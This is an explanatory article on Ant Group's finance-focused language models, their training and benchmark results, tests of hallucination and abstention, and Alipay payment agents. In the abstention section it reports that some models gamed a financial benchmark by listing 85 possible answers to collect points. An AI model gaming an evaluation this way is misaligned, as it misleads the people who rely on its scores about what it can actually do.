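He does not argue for special training in finance in any of these remarks, and no talk by him at WAIC or the Bund conference in 2025 or 2026 has been found. His colleagues continued to argue for it. Wang Wei, chief technology officer of Ant Digital Technologies, said the company had "evolved toward specialized solutions" rather than "sticking with generic models", according to KrASIA's *Ant debuts finance-focused large model as AI takes hold in banking*. Zhao Wenbiao, who runs the same company, said in 2024 that large models were hard to adapt to industry,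 and 光子星球's *对话蚂蚁数科负责人* (2026) reported that he still thought so.

### Agentar-Fin-R1

Ant Digital Technologies launched Agentar-Fin-R1 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. Zheng, Du and colleagues (*Agentar-Fin-R1*, 2025) built it from Qwen3, Alibaba's open general model, in sizes of 8 and 32 billion parameters. They used models to turn vetted financial documents into training examples, each with a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. Other models then checked the examples, and finance experts reviewed a sample.

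The first stage of training resembles the fine-tuning Ant used in 2023, but gives more weight to tasks the model finds hard. For each type of task, the team measured how often the model found a right answer within a few attempts, did the same for several other models, and computed:

weight = α × (1 − own success rate) + β × max(0, others' success rate − own success rate) + γ

Suppose α and β are 1 and γ is 0.1. If the model succeeds on a task 40% of the time and the others succeed 70% of the time, the task gets a weight of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. If they all succeed 90% of the time, the weight is 0.2. The second stage adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems repeatedly and training makes the more successful attempts more likely.

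Ant ran all the tests below. FinEval 1.0 and FinanceIQ are finance tests from outside Ant, Finova is Ant's own finance test, and MATH-500 is a general mathematics test. FinEval 1.0 is different from Fin-Eval, which Ant wrote in 2023.

| Model | FinEval 1.0 | FinanceIQ | Finova | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentar-Fin-R1-32B | 87.7 | 86.8 | 69.9 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (its base) | 80.5 | 78.0 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
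| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | 84.9 | 84.0 | 61.3 | 95.2 |
| GPT-o1 (general) | 81.3 | 78.7 | 60.5 | 94.8 |

The comparison with Qwen3-32B is the most useful, because it shows what the extra training added. Ant's 2023 announcement included no such comparison. The training raised each finance score by 7 to 10 points and lowered mathematics performance by less than two points. Some of the extra examples were about general reasoning, so the finance examples may not account for all of the gains.

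The five finance models from other companies did much worse. All five were built on older general models, and all had a lower average on the three finance tests than Qwen3-32B, though the best was only 0.02 points behind. A finance model's lead over general models may therefore last only until the next general model comes out, unless its maker repeats the training on a newer base.

Finova has 1,350 questions, many of them from real business use, and its separate parts show where the training helped:

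| Part of Finova | Questions | Qwen3-32B | Agentar-Fin-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what the user wants | 150 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Picking out financial terms | 360 | 72.2 | 86.7 |
| Choosing tools | 258 | 41.1 | 53.9 |
| Answering faithfully from sources | 100 | 44.0 | 69.0 |
| Complex reasoning | 282 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Safety and compliance | 200 | 84.5 | 87.0 |

The gains in picking out terms, choosing tools and answering from sources are too large to be luck. The gain in safety and compliance is five more right answers out of 200, which could easily be luck, although Zheng and colleagues describe the score as far above every other model's. The improvement in complex reasoning is just as small. Special training seems to have improved the model's judgement less than its handling of an assistant's routine steps, which its training examples also covered. The model still needs outside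 filters and human review because it gets 13% of compliance questions wrong.

### Ling-3.0-flash-Fin and the grading of research

Ant Group's next finance model, Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, had the narrower purpose of investment research: finding figures, comparing documents, updating valuation spreadsheets and drafting reports. Ant made it from its general model Ling-3.0-flash and released it at the Bund conference in September 2026.

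Ling-3.0-flash-Fin has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, because a small routing network sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Ling-3.0-flash-Fin needs about 10 billion operations per token, while the older Agentar-Fin-R1-32B, which uses all its parameters every time, needs 64 billion. But a firm must still keep all 124 billion parameters in memory, which takes about 250 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 64 gigabytes for Agentar-Fin-R1-32B.

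Yueyin, who leads the finance model's team, explained the choice of field in 智东西's *蚂蚁百灵负责人：AGI不止Coding一条路，好模型要走向真实世界* (2026). Banks mostly buy models for customer service and credit approval, which Yueyin thinks rely less on long, difficult reasoning. Investment research is harder, and parts of it, such as valuations, can be checked, which makes them suitable for training. Yueyin also said that two in three sample items from overseas data suppliers were wrong, and that Ant had brought in people with 10 or 20 years in the markets to help make better data.

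The model's performance is hard to judge because Ant Group's release gives no benchmark scores and no comparison with Ling-3.0-flash. It only calls the model's results "competitive" on a list of benchmarks. 智东西 reported that the model beat leading general models in several tests of investment research, though Ant says in the model card that key assumptions, valuations and investment conclusions need professional review.

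The card also recommends a "temperature" of 1, a setting at which the model chooses tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same company can produce different valuations. An analyst can run the model several times to see how much the valuations vary, but a bank that wants the same answer every time would have to change the recommended settings and retest the model.

Ant released a benchmark, FinFIRST, with the model. Experts wrote its 123 research tasks with help from investment bankers at China International Capital Corporation. Most financial benchmarks compare a model's final answer with the right one. FinFIRST also grades how the model reached its answer, using 701 criteria worth a total of 12,300 points.

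For example, a task might ask how much a company's free cash flow grew in 2025. An expert might give points for using the annual report instead of a news article, defining free cash flow the same way in both years, using the restated 2024 figure, and calculating the growth correctly. A model that copies the right growth rate from a blog would get full marks on an ordinary benchmark but lose most of its points here, which is fair because the blog may be wrong next time.

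Partial credit would let a model score 80% by doing 80% of every task well, even if it got the final figure wrong each time. A firm would also want to know the share of tasks completed without a serious mistake, but 123 tasks give only a rough estimate. If that share were 70%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

### Do finance models beat general models?

*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) begins its timeline of finance models with BloombergGPT, from early 2023. Bloomberg, a financial data company, trained this 50-billion-parameter model on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, Li and colleagues found in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4, a general model, did better than it on several tasks, including calculations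 based on company reports. BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of people and organisations.

A recent independent test had a similar result. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions in the style of professional exams for investment analysts and accountants. On complete questions in English, five general models got between 74% and 81% right, while five finance models got between 2% and 58%. The lowest score is far below what random guessing would get, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required format. DianJin-R1-32B, a finance model that they grouped with the reasoning models, scored 73%.

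Four of the five finance models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, while most of the general models were large commercial systems. The test therefore shows which models a firm should prefer if it can use any of them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of financial training. The 15 models tested did not include Agentar-Fin-R1.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of finance training. It has models read American company filings and rank shares by how well they will do, then measures the correlation between those rankings and later returns. Finance models as a group did slightly better over one period, by about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but had no reliable advantage in the other. Comparisons with related general models were mixed. Fino1-14B did worse than Qwen2.5-14B in all five versions of the test for the first period, while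 two 8-billion-parameter finance models beat Qwen3-8B in all five. General Qwen models had the highest scores overall. The best correlation was under 0.08, so none of the models predicted returns well.

Some indirect evidence suggests that financial training could still help. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models on 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial exams, which are too recent for most models to have seen in training. Open models, whose weights can be downloaded, scored below the best closed ones, although one open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reportedly beat GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark. The paper's explanation is that open models have nearly caught up in the fields their developers prioritise, which do not include Japanese finance. If so, further training in such a neglected field could help a lot, but this comparison of open and closed models does not show that a finance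 model would do better.

These results support the claim that good financial training can improve a given base model on the tasks it covers, but not the stronger claim that a financial firm needs a finance model because general models can't do the work.

### Cost, privacy and sources

A firm may still prefer a small finance model because of its cost. In Ant's tests, Agentar-Fin-R1-8B averaged 77.6 on the three finance benchmarks, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single graphics card, so a bank could run many copies cheaply.

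Speed matters as well. Yueyin pointed out that an answer that takes two hours is useless to someone trading within the day.

Training now takes less data and time. Zheng and colleagues found that a carefully chosen tenth of their 300,000 examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over five tests from 71.4 to 74.4, compared with 74.8 when they trained on the whole set without weighting. In December 2025, Wang Lei of Ant Digital Technologies said that open base models had shortened the development cycle for specialised models from several months to two weeks, according to Wallstreetcn. This makes it more realistic to retrain whenever a better base model appears.

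Banks also have reasons not to send customers' data to another company's servers. Ant lets users run Ling-3.0-flash-Fin on their own machines and connect it to their own databases, and says it gives preference to official sources that a reader can trace. These are advantages over a closed model, but a bank can also run an open general model privately, connect it to the same databases and require it to cite them. Privacy is a reason to choose open weights, and traceability depends mostly on the search system around the model. Of the three practical reasons, only cost clearly favours financial training.

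### Hallucination and knowing when not to answer

A 2025 University of Hong Kong test of 37 models gives some indication of how reliable the underlying general models were. Jiang and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100 on factual accuracy and on faithfulness to instructions and sources, then averaged the two. GPT-5 in thinking mode had the highest average, 86 (72 for facts and 100 for faithfulness). ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese model, with 73. Qwen3 in thinking mode, from the family Agentar-Fin-R1 is built on, averaged 65, with 55 for facts. The lowest average was 41.

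Some of the factual questions were traps. In one, the user asked for a better phone than the iPhone they had owned in 2000, seven years before the first iPhone, and a model recommended an "iPhone 2" from 2001. A bank's customers would mostly ask more ordinary questions, so a score of 72 does not mean that 28% of answers in a banking app would be false. The perfect faithfulness score also does not rule out errors. All the faithfulness scores are multiples of four, which suggests that there were only 25 questions, and a model with a true error rate as high as 11% could pass 25 in a row. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

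A good adviser also notices when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Dai and colleagues tested models on this by removing a fact the answer depended on, such as which accounting standard applied, and replacing the expected answer with "none of the above". In English, the five general models chose "none of the above" between 57% and 72% of the time. Fin-R1, a finance model with only 7 billion parameters, chose it 84.5% of the time. For example, when a tax question lacked a comparable market price, Fin-R1 identified the gap and did not select a figure.

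That is impressive for such a small model, but "none of the above" was the right choice for every question in this part of the test, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100%. Dai and colleagues therefore also checked whether the explanation named the missing fact. Fin-R1 named it 42.5% of the time. XuanYuan3-70B, another finance model, picked the right option slightly more often than Fin-R1 but named the missing fact only 8.4% of the time. The check covered eight open models but not the five general ones above, so it is unclear whether Fin-R1 would beat those too.

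Training can encourage a model to admit ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, it should answer only when its expected score, p − c(1 − p), is above zero, which means p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Yueyin told 智东西 that Ant's reward for its finance model gives extra weight to declining to answer rather than inventing something. Some models had responded to uncertainty in a financial benchmark by listing 85 possible answers to collect the points, but a real client would accept two or three at most. Lingyao, who leads Ant's base language model, said that the more often a model declines, the lower its accuracy may be on an ordinary benchmark. A company that wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to let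 its model guess.

### Agents that pay

Mistakes cost more when a model can spend money. At the 2026 Bund conference, Ant showed an Alipay assistant that could follow an instruction such as "buy me a coffee at 10 every morning", as 胡敏 reported in *大模型牌桌上，蚂蚁如何出牌？* (2026). The assistant has to remember the instruction, find a shop, place the order and pay.

Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, listed five things that such agents need, according to 快科技's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：做智能体商业爆发的“催化剂”* (2026). The first is authorisation, which sets what the agent may do, such as buy one coffee a day for up to 30 yuan. The second is identity. Payment companies already verify customers and merchants, and Han wants them to verify agents too. The third is assessment, so that the customer's agent can judge whether the coffee shop's agent can fill the order. The fourth is protection of funds, including fraud detection, and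 the fifth is an audit trail. If the wrong drink arrives, the record should show whether the customer gave the wrong instruction, the agent misunderstood it, something went wrong in passing it on, or the shop made a mistake.

Authorisation keeps the agent within the customer's instructions and, by limiting the loss from a wrong order, lowers the accuracy the agent needs. If each correct order saves the customer 2 yuan worth of time and a wrong one costs at most 30 yuan, the break-even formula gives a tolerable error rate of about 6%. Without the limit, a wrong order could cost far more, so the agent would have to be far more accurate.

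Assessment is harder because someone has to set a minimum standard. Han gave no figure. A 99% minimum has been credited to Wei Tao, Ant's security chief, but no original report of it has turned up. It would be low for payments anyway, since it would allow 3 million failures among the AI payments Alipay has already handled.

People at Ant also differ on how much human supervision financial AI needs. Wang Wei told 环球网 in 2025 that financial agents would eventually run the business rather than work alongside people. A year later, the model card for Ling-3.0-flash-Fin still calls for professional review.

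According to Zhang Yunshan's report for the Chinese news outlet 潮新闻, Han said adoption in 2026 had been much slower than expected because merchants won't build agents until customers use them, and customers have few agents to use. When asked, he said Ant's own data did not yet show the boom he was predicting.

If use grows, disputes will too. An audit trail can show who made a mistake, but it doesn't settle who pays when the customer's agent simply misunderstood. Cao Gang of Ant Digital Technologies told 环球网 in 2025 that the industry needed to decide who is responsible for AI errors.
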